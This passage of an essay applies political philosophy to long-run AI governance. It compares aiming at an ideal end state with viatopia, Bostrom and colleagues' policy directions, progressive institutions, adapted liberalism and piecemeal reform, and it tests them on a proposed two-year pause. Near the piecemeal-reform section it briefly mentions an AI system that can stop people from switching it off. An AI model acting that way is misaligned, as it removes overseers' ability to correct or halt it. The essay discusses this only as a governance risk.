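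Gillis replied that theories about the nearer future, such as the future of work, needn't be strange. The reader answered that existing institutes already study the near-term questions, and that the long-term ones become strange very quickly. The future of work, the reader said, soon raises the question of whether digital workers should be legal persons. Gillis conceded that he hadn't taken the problem seriously enough, though he thought he and the reader still disagreed about how far it extended.

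The reader's objection is about reputation, since a strange theory can still be true. But the medieval comparison supports a more serious objection. If an educated European in the year 1000 had tried to design the best government for our time, she would probably have asked how to find a wise and pious king. Her neighbours might have thought this sensible, but she would have been wrong and had no way of finding out.

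### Three things a planner would have to know

An ideal used as a target must specify institutions as well as principles, while a benchmark needs only principles. Three people might agree that everyone affected by powerful AI should have a say in it, but one wants a world assembly to run the systems, another trusts national regulators, and the third thinks people have most say when they can switch between competing suppliers. Despite their shared principle, the first would see a treaty founding a world body as progress and the third would see it as a disaster.

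A planner who wants to aim at an ideal therefore has to know:

1. which institutions would be ideal if people had them
2. which institutions people could actually reach
3. which steps, taken now, lead there

The epistemic objection is that nobody knows these things well enough to give up a fairly certain gain for them.

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus concentrated on the difficulty of predicting how an ideal society would work. We judge institutions by predicting their effects, and we are often wrong even about small changes to familiar ones. Economists can correct their model if a country raises its minimum wage and unemployment doesn't rise as they expected, but nobody can correct a model of a society that has never existed. Gaus argued that the errors also grow as the imagined society gets further from any real one, because a mistake about one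 institution leads to mistakes about every institution that depends on it. Even without that effect, someone who is 90% sure of each of ten independent predictions should be only about 35% sure that all ten are right. In a later reply to critics, Gaus (2018) said the book's main theme was that social philosophy studies complex systems. The tyranny in the title refers to people ignoring that complexity and making their world less just in pursuit of an ideal that may be mistaken.

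Wiens raised the second difficulty, concluding that so many variables interact in such complicated ways that judging whether a distant objective is feasible is "beyond human cognitive capacity". The third, from Barrett, is that even someone who knew the ideal and knew it was feasible would have to predict how people will respond to each step, how others will respond to them, and which inventions and wars will intervene. He doubts that anyone could have foreseen how the printing press or the internet would change institutions. The effects of advanced AI are at least as hard to foresee, and anyone planning its long-run governance has to predict them.

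Gaus drew on evidence about how far ahead people can predict from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring political forecasts. The forecasters with the best records sometimes do surprisingly well on questions five to ten years ahead, but do little better than chance much beyond that. This evidence isn't conclusive. Hardly anybody has made precise forecasts for fifty years ahead and had them scored, so at that range we mostly lack evidence that anyone has the skill. Planning also differs from forecasting, because a planner tries to make her prediction come true while her opponents try to prevent it.

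Barrett concludes that our foresight fades with distance and with the size of the change. An ideal end state for AI is usually both far off and very different from anything people have tried. He rejects the stronger claim that societies are so chaotic that every small reform has unpredictable effects everywhere, because societies are fairly stable and many deliberate reforms have worked. That claim would count against all reform, including the inspection law.

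### A target that moves

Even a planner who gets all three right today may find that the answers change. Karl Popper made this objection in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). If the aim may change considerably while people are pursuing it, they may discover at any moment that their earlier steps lead away from the new aim. If they then change direction, they run the same risk again.

The aim can change in two ways. First, people may change their views about justice. Suppose they set up a world body in which only human beings have a vote, and later become convinced that some AI systems have interests that count. By their new standards, the body they aimed for was never ideal. Second, their views may stay the same while circumstances change. A world body might control the most capable systems by controlling the few data centres large enough to train them. If researchers then find a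 way to train equally capable systems on ordinary computers, the body no longer controls anything important, even if it was built exactly to plan. People who change their minds may also be unable to turn back, because the earlier steps have created officials and companies that depend on the old plan.

Defenders of targets rarely deny any of this. More often they reply that they don't need a complete ideal. A planner could describe only a few features of the best society, enough to guide reform. But people don't need a theory of the ideal to find the obvious features, such as the absence of slavery. The features that people disagree about depend on the rest of the arrangement, so a planner can't settle one of them while leaving the rest blank. For example, whether one body or several should control the most capable AI systems depends on how easily people could build such systems in secret,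 whether voters could remove the officials in charge, and much else.

Another reply, which Gillis also gave, is that an ideal can be provisional: we aim at our best guess and revise it as we learn. But anyone who says this concedes most of what Popper wanted. The reason to give up a gain today was to help bring about the end state, and that reason gets weaker the more we expect to want a different end state by the time we arrive. Provisional targets make sense when the revisions are likely to be small. If the founders of a world body expect to change their minds only about how many seats it should have, most of their work will still be useful, but it may not be if they expect to learn whether AI systems deserve votes or whether anyone can control the technology at all.

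People can keep an ideal without aiming to reach it. *Can ideal political theory be valuable for a pragmatist* (2013), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, treats ideal theory as inspiration for political debate rather than as a proposal for a law. Thinking about a society where nobody has to work might help people notice how much of their present unhappiness comes from their jobs, even if they never try to build that society. Cohen (2024) suspects that ideal theory can also guide people in the real world and argues that the philosopher David Schmidtz is too quick to discard it, though Cohen says he may be coming round to Schmidtz's view. Laurence (2023), in *Justice in Theory and Practice*, surveys a newer group of philosophers, himself included, who defend utopian theory as a practical guide. Those who defend aiming at an ideal still have to explain when it justifies accepting a definite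 loss, given that the ideal is uncertain.

### What the trade looks like in numbers

Suppose governments have enough political support for only one measure this year. An inspection law would bring a certain gain of 10 units. A treaty to found a world body would bring nothing now, but it is a step towards an end state worth 100. The units are invented, and so are the following chances:

- The end state really is ideal: 0.5.
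- If it is, this step leads to it: 0.4.
- If both are true, it is still ideal on arrival: 0.5.

None of the three guesses is especially pessimistic, but the chance that everything goes right is only 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. The treaty therefore has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 = 10, the same as the inspection law.

A small change in the middle chance breaks the tie. The treaty is worth 7.5 if that chance is 0.3 and 12.5 if it is 0.5, and nobody can tell those chances apart for a step whose effects will take decades. There may also be a deadline. *Improved governance on the critical path to AI* concedes that improving governance is a slow way to influence AI, which might be very helpful by 2070 but not by 2030. If there is only an even chance that the world body arrives before the systems it is supposed to control, the treaty's value falls from 10 to 5.

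People who stress the long run would say that 100 is far too low, since a good arrangement could last for a very long time. If success is worth 1,000, the treaty's expected value is 100, and it would beat the inspection law at any chance of success above one in a hundred. So critics can't dismiss the target merely by showing that it will probably fail. But this calculation assumes that failure does no harm, and a bad arrangement could also last for a very long time. If there is a 0.15 chance that the treaty locks in a world body as bad as the ideal one is good, its expected value is 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.15 × 1,000 = −50, so higher stakes alone don't make the treaty a good way to improve the long run.

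Another option is a flexible one, perhaps a treaty that lapses unless governments renew it, with a 0.3 chance of leading to a good but not ideal future worth 80. The table leaves out the risk of a bad lock-in to keep the comparison simple.

| Option | Chance of success | End state worth 100 | End state worth 1,000 | End state worth 1,000, good future worth 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection law | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
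| Step towards the end state | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Flexible option | 0.3 | 24 | 24 | 240 |

When the end state is worth 100, the flexible option beats both of the others even though it doesn't lead to the ideal, so the ideal may not be the best thing to aim at. When the end state is worth 1,000, the step towards it wins by 100 to 24, but that result depends on leaving the value of the good future at 80. If the ideal is worth more because it would last so long, a good future that lasts as long should be worth more too. The last column shows the results if both values rise tenfold.

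With these chances, the flexible option is three times as likely to succeed, so it wins whenever the good future is worth more than a third of the ideal one. Somebody who thinks that the best possible future is vastly better than a merely good one has a reason to gamble on the ideal. Somebody who thinks that a good future already has most of what matters does not. Better forecasts would help with the chances, but they can't settle this disagreement, which is about value. (Working for institutions that are good at improving themselves is an option of the flexible kind. So is aiming for what the philosopher William MacAskill calls viatopia, an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future.)

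### When an end state deserves weight

An end state deserves most weight when a present choice would lock in an arrangement, as with the five-year agency that can make itself impossible to remove. The officials' decision to set up the agency puts that arrangement in place, so they don't have to guess whether a long series of steps will lead to it, and the 0.4 in the calculation rises to nearly 1.

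Lock-in doesn't help with the other two chances, and it makes the last one worse. An arrangement that nobody can change has to be right when it begins and stay right for as long as it lasts, so ideals give better grounds for refusing a permanent arrangement than for accepting one. Imagine a charter that gives every existing state one vote in the world body, forever. One critic's ideal allocates votes by population, another's gives votes to AI systems with interests of their own, and a third's has no states. They will never agree on a replacement, but each can see that the charter rules out something that might turn out to be right, so they can agree to remove "forever". Anyone defending the clause would have to be confident that all three are wrong.

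The founding moments that Karnofsky describes are milder cases of the same thing. A company writing its first charter can adopt an unusual design the same day, so it has good reason to consult people who have thought about ideal designs. It doesn't need to be certain that the design is right, especially if it includes a rule for replacing the charter periodically.

In cases that don't involve lock-in, an end state can still carry some weight. It counts for more if several rival ideals recommend the same step, because that step may be worth taking even if most of them are wrong. It also counts for more if it is close to something people have already tried, since the errors Gaus describes are then likely to be smaller. If two measures are otherwise about equally good, even a weak reason to think that one leads somewhere better is enough to choose it. If none of these conditions holds, a government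 should not give up a working inspection law for a first step towards a distant world body just because that body would be ideal.

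## Choosing an aim short of an end state

A government that keeps its inspection law and decides not to pursue a distant world body still needs some idea of where the law should lead. It has to decide how strict to make the inspections, whether to share the results with other countries, and what to do if the inspectors find something alarming. Several aims could guide these choices without specifying an end state. The government could aim for an intermediate state from which people can choose well later, or only for a direction of change. It could build institutions that are good at improving themselves, keep and adapt a liberal order, or deal with problems as they arise.

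The aims are easier to compare when applied to a specific choice. Suppose a government is considering a law that would bar its developers from training systems more capable than their current ones for two years. Safety researchers would have time to catch up, but sick people would wait longer for new medicines, and developers in another country might take the lead.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

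MacAskill set out the idea of an intermediate state in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works. A viatopia is a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

The most practical part of the essay is a list of "societal primary goods". Rawls used the term primary goods for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's version covers things that would benefit a society whatever future its members are aiming for:

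- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

He adds some conditions that help a society steer. Many different futures should stay possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win over time. Decision procedures should help people get what they value, and the arrangement should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. He presents the list as provisional.

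MacAskill thinks utopians have a bad record, but he doesn't think it is enough to fix the most urgent problems one by one. During the transition to superintelligence, people will face many huge problems at once and will need a way to decide which come first. People who fix problems one by one want less war and fewer catastrophes, as do people who aim for viatopia, but the two groups differ most over keeping options open. Suppose a company offers to cure a common cancer in return for permanent control of all medical AI. Somebody who looks only at the most urgent problem may accept, while somebody aiming for viatopia has a reason to object to the control being permanent.

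Being "on track" for a near-best future seems to require a picture of the best one, which would bring the ideal back in. MacAskill makes the standard explicit in a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* Let B be the value of a best feasible outcome, which he places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A well-informed observer today would give only one chance in ten thousand to anything better. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half of B:

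E(V) ≥ 0.5B.

If B is 100, a society with a 70% chance of a future worth 90 and a 30% chance of one worth 0 has an expected value of 63, so it qualifies. If the bad future is instead a lasting tyranny worth −50, the expected value falls to 63 − 15 = 48 and the society no longer qualifies, although its chance of a near-best future is still 70%.

So we do end up using the ideal, but as a scale rather than a blueprint. Nobody has to describe the best future, but somebody has to guess how much better it would be than the futures we can describe. As with the benchmark view, we can rank two societies by expected value without B. We need B only to say whether either has passed the halfway mark.

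*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows with an example that the halfway mark can also mislead. A small group with good morals could try to seize power and end democracy. The coup has a 20% chance of success, and if it succeeds, society will be worth 50% of the maximum. Alternatively, society could keep markets and democracy and be certain of 45%. The coup's expected value is 10% of the maximum (0.2 × 50%), compared with 45% for the liberal strategy. But only the coup offers any chance of a viatopia, so anyone who tried to maximise that chance would back it.

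MacAskill can reject that rule and compare the strategies by expected value, and 45 is better than 10. He also defines an outcome as the whole history of a society, so people who think that no future founded on a coup could be near-best can assign such a future a lower value from the start. But if we choose by expected value, the 50% threshold doesn't affect the choice, and all that remains of viatopia is the list of goods. This may not matter much, since a teenager can decide whether to stay at school without knowing whether her life will be at least half as good as the best possible one.

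The long reflection is one version of viatopia. Toby Ord and MacAskill used the phrase for a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and can debate what the most flourishing society would be. In 2022 MacAskill thought that many centuries of this would be worthwhile before people did anything irreversible, such as spreading across the stars. Goldstein and Salib object that free economies grow, and that growth brings radical change. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. To spend two centuries preparing for such a change, people would have to prevent it in the meantime, and Goldstein and Salib wonder whether that would require bans on AI development and space settlement.

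They consider two ways around the problem. The first is that liberal societies have perhaps been reflecting for centuries already, but then it isn't clear what the proposal adds. The second is that a superintelligence could do the reflecting, perhaps in an hour. MacAskill has moved some way towards this second view. He now says that with so much machine thinking available, the process might be short and viatopia need not last long. But people would still have to decide what to do with the answer. If a government forces everyone to obey it, the arrangement is illiberal. If the machine may only argue publicly for its conclusions, and they are far from what people believe, it may persuade hardly anybody.

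MacAskill promised later essays on what viatopia would look like in practice. In the following months Forethought published papers by him on parts of the question, including an international project to build artificial general intelligence, the character that AI systems should have, and "moral public goods", which are things like the end of poverty that many people care about a little but not enough to pay for alone. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he compared viatopia to the American Constitutional Convention. The idea is to lock in a process of deliberation that leaves room for experiments, rather than an outcome. He also argued for spreading power widely, because any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views and, with nobody to push back, is unlikely to improve them. Schmidt and Barrett include the constitution that the Convention wrote among their examples of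 institutions that are hard to change.

### A direction of change

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) start from whatever the reader already believes about policy and ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change it. They avoid naming even an intermediate state. For example, if someone now gives economic equality a weight of X, then in the special circumstances Y that superintelligence would bring, she should give it a new weight, *f*Y(X).

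In the simplest case, *f* adds a fixed amount. Suppose a libertarian gives equality a weight of 2 out of 10 and a socialist gives it 7. If the new circumstances call for one more point, they should move to 3 and 8. They still disagree, but each has learned something about policy without converting the other. In mathematical terms, *f* acts as a vector field, giving each political position an arrow that shows how it should change. In other cases, *f* changes what people should mean by equality, because some kinds of inequality stop mattering and others become more important.

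The method works only if the arrows form a pattern. If superintelligence had a different implication for every ideology, *f* would just be a long list of separate answers. Bostrom and colleagues also leave out advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, if the new circumstances gave every state a stronger reason to attack its rivals, "attack each other more" would be a pattern, but every state would be worse off if they all followed it.

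They find twelve or so considerations that deserve extra weight, in four groups.

| Group | What superintelligence might change | What deserves more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Both the possible gains and the possible losses become enormous | Rapid progress, AI safety, the ability to stabilise the world in an emergency, and avoiding chaos |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk, and wealth and power may change hands suddenly | Benefits for everybody, at least a little generosity towards many different values, and continuity |
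| Population | People can create and copy digital minds | Preventing their mistreatment, and coordinating decisions about how many to create |
| Process | Events become faster, stranger and more technical | Wisdom and technical understanding, the capacity to act quickly or slow things down, and adaptable norms |

Under efficiency, rapid progress matters partly because people alive today would like to enjoy the results, and some might live much longer if the medicine arrives in time. Safety matters because the risk of extinction may not be small, and developers racing each other may cut corners. Bostrom and colleagues also include an emergency clause, the most startling item, which would make drastic measures possible if a catastrophe would otherwise follow. For example, if somebody invented a cheap device that could destroy humanity, preventing its use might take intensive global surveillance,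 strict suppression of dangerous knowledge, or a single decision-making authority for the whole world.

Their argument for sharing the benefits starts with a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Whoever builds a superintelligence exposes her to the risk, so fairness requires that she also get part of the gain. The size of the gain also supports generosity. They calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output could give everyone $40,000 a year. For a state that rich, giving 0.1% instead of nothing could transform the lives of poor people abroad, while the difference between 1% and 10% might hardly matter. They therefore care more about making sure the level of altruism isn't zero than about raising its average. They also treat continuity as a kind of insurance, since most people would rather be certain of control over their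 own life than have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives.

The population group covers digital minds, which people could mistreat without noticing because such minds may have no face or voice. If digital minds could vote and copy themselves, a society would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let rich people buy elections by paying for copies.

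The process group is about how people make decisions. Bostrom and colleagues describe wisdom as reliably getting the most important things approximately right, which includes being able to drop a mistaken plan. They want norms to be adaptable because superintelligence could undermine some norms that work well today. For instance, if an AI system could talk almost anyone into almost anything, consent would no longer show that a deal was fair, and the law might have to require that each person have a qualified AI adviser.

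The obvious objection is that the arrows conflict and don't show how far to go. Rapid progress conflicts with caution, and emergency powers could produce the concentration of control that continuity is meant to prevent. The second-best problem also returns, since a government that can act quickly on a global scale but lacks wisdom may be more dangerous than one that lacks both that ability and wisdom. Bostrom and colleagues say that a strong proposal should meet every consideration to a high degree, and they leave the details to proposals that suit particular actors. This is a fair division of labour, but the hard trade-offs remain. They also assume the arrival of superintelligence without arguing for it, and anyone who rejects that assumption has no reason to follow the arrows.

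### Institutions that are better at getting better

Barrett's alternative to the blueprint is to make institutions more "progressive", meaning better at improving over time. Schmidt and Barrett apply this to the very long run and distinguish urgent from patient reform. Urgent reformers set up institutions as soon as possible to deal with pressing dangers such as engineered pandemics. Patient reformers try to achieve good institutions eventually, even if it takes a very long time, for example by helping people experiment and learn.

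An institution needs at least three capacities to keep improving: learning, flexibility and selection. An inspection law, for example, helps people learn if inspectors publish what they missed, or if neighbouring countries try different methods and compare the results. It is flexible if the legislature can amend it before it is out of date. Selection means that good versions spread and bad ones disappear, perhaps because voters punish failure or because other governments copy a method that works. These capacities depend on each other. Nobody can act on the inspectors' findings if the law can't be amended, and when a law is easy to amend but nobody is learning what works, the best-organised lobby can rewrite it every year.

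An advantage of this approach is that reformers don't have to predict how an unfamiliar society would work. They only have to judge whether a change makes it easier to notice and correct mistakes, which is a question about the near future. Early gains may also lead to further ones. Schmidt and Barrett cite work by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson on virtuous cycles, in which more inclusive economies tend to produce more inclusive politics, and vice versa.

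But "better" needs a standard, and selection can favour the wrong things. If developers move to whichever country has the laxest inspections, and other governments copy that country to win them back, lax inspection will spread. A defender can answer that people choose what to select for. If governments publish the number of serious accidents under each method, and insurers charge more where accidents are common, careful inspection has a better chance of spreading. Somebody still has to decide what counts as an improvement, but they only need a list of what matters to do so.

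A commenter on MacAskill's essay wanted viatopia "all the way down". The commenter feared that a society in viatopia would eventually settle on a grand vision that was really narrow and pitiable, and suggested that people should never treat any answer as final. The capacity to improve would then be the permanent aim, whereas MacAskill treats it as a means to a further end.

### Liberalism forever

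Goldstein and Salib think people already have institutions of this kind, namely markets that democratic governments regulate. They argue that these are the best institutions for the far future as well as for today. They take the standard arguments for markets and democracy and check whether the assumptions behind each would still hold under advanced AI, explosive economic growth and the settlement of space. A decision-maker who agrees with them will keep both institutions, correct market failures, redistribute some of the gains, and change the details where AI would break them.

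Present fears about AI have been compared with Marx's fears about industry. Marx saw real dangers, such as falling wages and the accumulation of capital, and concluded that capitalism had to be abolished. Instead, liberal countries built welfare states and broke up monopolies, and no one in Marx's time could have predicted the details. The comparison is encouraging, but it is a single case. Workers then could also strike because factories needed them, and AI may remove that leverage.

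Goldstein and Salib's best argument is that voters can correct mistakes. Voters may know too little to recognise the best AI policy, but they need only notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. This ability becomes more valuable as the future becomes harder to predict and bad policies become easier to entrench. Goldstein and Salib concede that another argument, that voting pools people's knowledge, will weaken if technology makes individual predictions very accurate.

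Goldstein and Salib respond to the fear of lock-in by arguing that it is mainly a question about institutions, not technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could preserve a set of values indefinitely, but they assumed a dominant institution that nobody could challenge militarily or economically. Goldstein and Salib observe that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, the separation of powers and individual rights are there to prevent one. They also doubt that groups with different values would agree to have AI systems enforce a permanent bargain between them, since contracts and legislation already offer commitments of many lengths.

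Their second, more surprising answer is that a lock-in of values may not matter much, because markets can raise welfare even when the people in them are selfish. They add that this works if welfare means getting what you prefer. If it depends on something else, such as pleasure or friendship, a permanent set of bad values is more worrying. Even if welfare does mean getting what you prefer, an efficient market can leave billions of people poor, since an outcome is efficient as long as nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Helping them would depend largely on redistribution, which people with locked-in values may not vote for. Digital minds with neither money nor votes would have no influence.

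The first answer depends heavily on elections still controlling the people in power. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance might let a regime survive without support from the public or from other elites. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology could also arm citizens, and that AI agents with goals of their own might bargain with rulers as human subjects did. But a ruler with obedient AI systems wouldn't have to bargain with them, and many developers are trying to make AI systems reliably obedient.

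Goldstein and Salib face the same difficulty when they answer the fear that humans will gradually lose influence as AI takes over their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in 2025 that a state living off taxes on AI would have little reason to represent its citizens, as is the case in some oil states. Goldstein and Salib reply that those states own the oil, while a government that taxes private owners of AI needs their cooperation. They add that if one company owned all the AI, voters could expropriate the company. This gives good reason to think that a working democracy would distribute the wealth from AI, but less reason to think that democracy would keep working.

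The name "liberalism forever" suggests the kind of permanent clause that people have most reason to refuse, though what would last is a procedure for changing almost everything else. Goldstein and Salib also expect large changes. To stop people winning elections by copying AI voters, they suggest capping the AI share of the vote, excluding AI systems that only do what one person tells them, or limiting AI reproduction. They think many such rules would have to go into the constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't alter them, so even this defence of correctable government recommends some deliberate lock-in.

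### Solving problems as they come

Popper gave the classic argument for having no distant aim. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* he recommended "piecemeal" reform, which means finding and fighting the worst and most urgent evils instead of pursuing the greatest good. People can agree that something is an evil, as with slavery, without agreeing on the best society, and they can reverse a small reform if it fails.

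The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a similar view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt it slowly, especially where errors are dangerous. Since nobody can predict which harms will come, they recommend improving society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. For example, software companies can use AI to find their own security flaws before attackers do, and governments can prepare for pandemics, which is useful whether or not anyone uses AI to start one. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands for safety, because this is hard to enforce, concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

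Events can overturn their forecast of slow change more easily than the rest of their argument. If change turned out to be fast, the case for resilience would still partly hold, since a hospital with good backups is better off whether AI advances slowly or quickly. The case against restrictions would weaken more, because faster change leaves less time to build defences.

Popper's followers can answer MacAskill's complaint about priorities, because fighting the most urgent evils first is a way of choosing among them. MacAskill also worries that this approach may tempt people to take short-term gains at the expense of the long run. Popper's followers can count lock-in as an evil and rank it very high once it is near, but this requires somebody to see it coming. A reformer who waits until a harm is visible will deal well with faulty hiring software, but may be too late to deal with a system that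 can stop people from switching it off.

### Whether to slow frontier AI

The five approaches give different advice about the two-year ban on training more capable systems.

Someone aiming for viatopia would ask whether society would be better placed to choose its future after the pause than without it. The pause might lower the risk of catastrophe and give people time to think and negotiate, but society would give up some abundance and scientific knowledge. The pause could also raise the risk if a less careful country took the lead. MacAskill uses the choice between speeding up and slowing down to show that fixing problems one by one isn't enough, but he doesn't say in the essay which is better. His list also gives no way to weigh safety against abundance. The aim can still support a pause if the next systems might close off many futures and if people will use the two years to become better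 at steering society.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend moving toward both speed and safety, so those directions don't determine whether to pause either. Their recommendations about process are more helpful, because they include governments that can decide quickly or, failing that, the ability to slow events down until governments can keep up. A reader who initially opposes the pause should therefore still want the means to impose one, such as a record of who is training what. How soon to use it depends partly on whom she cares about, since people who are old or ill today lose most from delay.

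Progressive institutions need time to learn. Suppose inspectors take a year to study a system and revise their rules, while developers release a much more capable system every four months. The new rules would be three generations behind by the time they were ready. If releases came once a year, the rules could keep up. This favours slowing development to the speed at which institutions can learn, perhaps through a steady limit rather than a two-year halt. It also favours letting the law lapse unless legislators find that the delay has improved safety.

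Goldstein and Salib are suspicious of anything that blocks growth, but a temporary law that voters can repeal threatens liberalism much less than a ban lasting centuries. Their own economics may also support some slowing. A developer that puts everyone at risk creates an externality, and they recommend taxes and liability for externalities. Liability after the event is useless if the victims are dead or the company can't pay, as Bostrom and colleagues point out when they propose compensating people for the risk itself. So a liberal government might charge developers in advance for the danger they create. This would slow development where the danger was greatest, without anyone having to set the length of a delay.

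Narayanan and Kapoor's approach counts most clearly against the ban, which would delay AI's benefits to avoid a danger they consider speculative. They would work on defences instead. A piecemeal reformer could still stop a particular system after inspectors found a serious flaw in it.

All five approaches can support finding out what the most capable systems do and being able to halt a dangerous one, and none gives a good reason for a permanent ban. They disagree about whether to slow development before anybody has found a serious flaw, and much of that disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks the next two years could bring an irreversible mistake will want the pause under almost any of these aims, provided she also expects it to work. Bostrom and colleagues differ from the others on a separate question, because their emergency clause would allow a single world authority, which Goldstein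 and Salib would regard as the main danger.

A government can also combine the aims. Charbel Raphael suggested in a forum comment that many communities could try out their own positive visions while a separate budget paid for solving the most pressing problems. Viatopia would be a shared culture that motivates people without committing them to a particular end state. He thought this culture would be the hardest part to create, since shared values usually come from history rather than design.

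The choice of emphasis depends on what the decision-maker doesn't know, and on what she can safely rely on.

| Aim | Suits someone who is unsure about | But she must be fairly confident that |
|---|---|---|
| Viatopia | What the best future would be | She knows which conditions would help people find out |
| A direction of change | Whose political values are right | Superintelligence is coming, and would change circumstances roughly as she expects |
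| Progressive institutions | Which institutions work best | There will be time for several rounds of trial and error |
| An adapted liberal order | What problems and opportunities the future will bring | Elections and markets will still constrain the powerful |
| Solving problems as they come | The distant effects of any reform | No single mistake will be impossible to undo |

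## Testing the route: feasibility, permissible means and transition costs

Whichever aim a government chooses, it has to check whether it can get there, by what means, and who would bear the burdens along the way. The usual starting point is Rawls's requirement that each step be permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. Simmons, who defends this requirement, has a strict standard for effectiveness. A step must remove the injustice it targets and also leave society better placed to reach perfect justice, as part of a programme that could get all the way there. If a just society would control AI publicly, an inspection law that ended a run of accidents could still fail Simmons's test by making private control respectable.

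People who doubt that anyone knows what perfect justice requires can't apply the test in this form, but they can still ask whether a step makes the later steps of their own plan easier or harder.

Judging what is politically possible requires a view of what is blocking change. Hendrix, a political theorist who starts from Simmons's account, argues that non-ideal theorists should generally relate their proposals to a theory of power. He considers three, drawn broadly from Mill, Marx and Foucault. If a company resists inspection, a follower of Mill might publish the accident figures and expect good arguments to win eventually. A follower of Marx would ask whose profits depend on secrecy. A follower of Foucault might notice that the regulators trained alongside the company's engineers and take the company's own measures of safety for granted. All three could support the same law but disagree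 about its chances.

### Feasible for whom

Roughly, an outcome is feasible if we could actually bring it about. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, turn this into a relation with several parts: it is feasible for some agent, in some circumstances, to bring about some outcome by doing something. A world body to control AI isn't feasible or infeasible in itself. It is infeasible for Portugal acting alone and may be feasible for the United States and China acting together. (Whether a proposal must therefore name its actor is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

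Two kinds of constraint limit what an agent can do. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, such as poverty, existing institutions and habits, make it less likely, and people can sometimes change them. Suppose a law required developers to use a single procedure that correctly decides, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a certain kind of harm. Developers would face a hard constraint, because mathematicians have proved that no such procedure exists. A law requiring each new system to pass a list of tests would face only soft constraints, such as a shortage of inspectors.

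An outcome is infeasible if it conflicts with a hard constraint. Otherwise its feasibility is a matter of degree and depends on how probable success is given the soft constraints. Critics have questioned whether the two kinds of constraint are really distinct, and human psychology is hard to classify as either. Nobody knows how much of people's reluctance to trust a rival power is fixed and how much would fade after ten years of successful inspections.

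An arrangement also has to be both accessible and stable. A world body might last for centuries if it existed, but no sequence of steps leads to it from here. A worldwide halt to AI training might be easy to reach in the month after a disaster but collapse within two years, because every country would gain by being the first to leave. Both properties can change over time. A government that has nobody qualified to inspect its AI companies this year could train two hundred inspectors and be able to inspect them in three years. So if a proposal is infeasible today, the right response is sometimes to work on the obstacles rather than drop it.

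### Unable or only unwilling

One popular way to measure feasibility is by the probability that the agents would succeed if they tried. Suppose the United States and China would have a 0.7 chance of agreeing a treaty if both seriously tried, but there is only a 0.05 chance that both will try. If a treaty is impossible unless both try, its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. By this measure, the treaty is quite feasible even though it is very unlikely.

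The philosopher David Estlund has long distinguished being unable to do something from being unwilling to do it. An executive who says she can't delay a release because she can't bring herself to give up her bonus is able to delay it but doesn't want to. Her unwillingness neither excuses her nor shows that a principle requiring the delay is mistaken. When people object that nobody will ever live up to a theory of justice, Estlund replies that he never claimed they would.

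He seems right about what the executive ought to do. But other people also have to decide what to do, given that she won't do it. Suppose a treaty requires small countries to hand over their AI chips in the first year and the great powers to admit inspectors in the third. The great powers could admit them, but everybody expects them to refuse. If they refuse, they will be to blame, but the small countries will already have given up their chips. A planner needs the 0.7 to say what the two governments owe everyone else, and the 0.035 to decide whether to rely on them.

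*Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* (Wiens 2014) instead models feasibility by extending the economist's production possibility frontier to political outcomes. In economics, the frontier shows the combinations of goods that an economy could produce with the resources it has. Applied to politics, it shows trade-offs that we would miss if we estimated the probability of each outcome separately. For example, a country with two hundred qualified inspectors might be able to enforce a national inspection law or staff a treaty body, but not both.

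*Making sense of feasibility constraints* argues that Wiens's account and Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's both describe the agent from outside, although the purpose of judging feasibility is to guide action. It recommends taking the agent's own perspective. For example, when a president is deciding whether to sign a treaty, her advisers can treat her reluctance as another obstacle and estimate its size, but she can't, because she is deciding whether to remain reluctant.

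The sociologist Erik Olin Wright put these questions into a checklist in *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010). He asked of any alternative to present institutions:

1. Is it desirable? Would it be better by the values we hold, leaving aside whether it would work?
2. Is it viable? If people set it up, would it keep producing the good results they wanted, or would side effects ruin it?
3. Is it achievable? Is there a way to get there from here, given the forces for and against it?

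Wright thought that people should work on viability even when they can't yet say whether an alternative is achievable. Nobody can predict which political openings will exist in thirty years, and what people can achieve depends partly on what they believe would work. This approach suits AI governance well. Engineers can find out now whether inspectors could tell what a data centre is training by examining its chips, and a government that one day wants a treaty will need the answer. Showing that a design is viable still doesn't show that it is achievable.

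### Whether the means must resemble the end

A route can be feasible and still be wrong to take. An ideal might serve here as a gauge, in the first section's sense. The simplest version of this idea holds that our means must resemble our end, so a campaign for democratic control of AI should itself be democratic. Some people defend this on practical grounds, since a movement whose members never vote gives them poor training for self-government. Others hold that means that don't fit the ideal are wrong in themselves.

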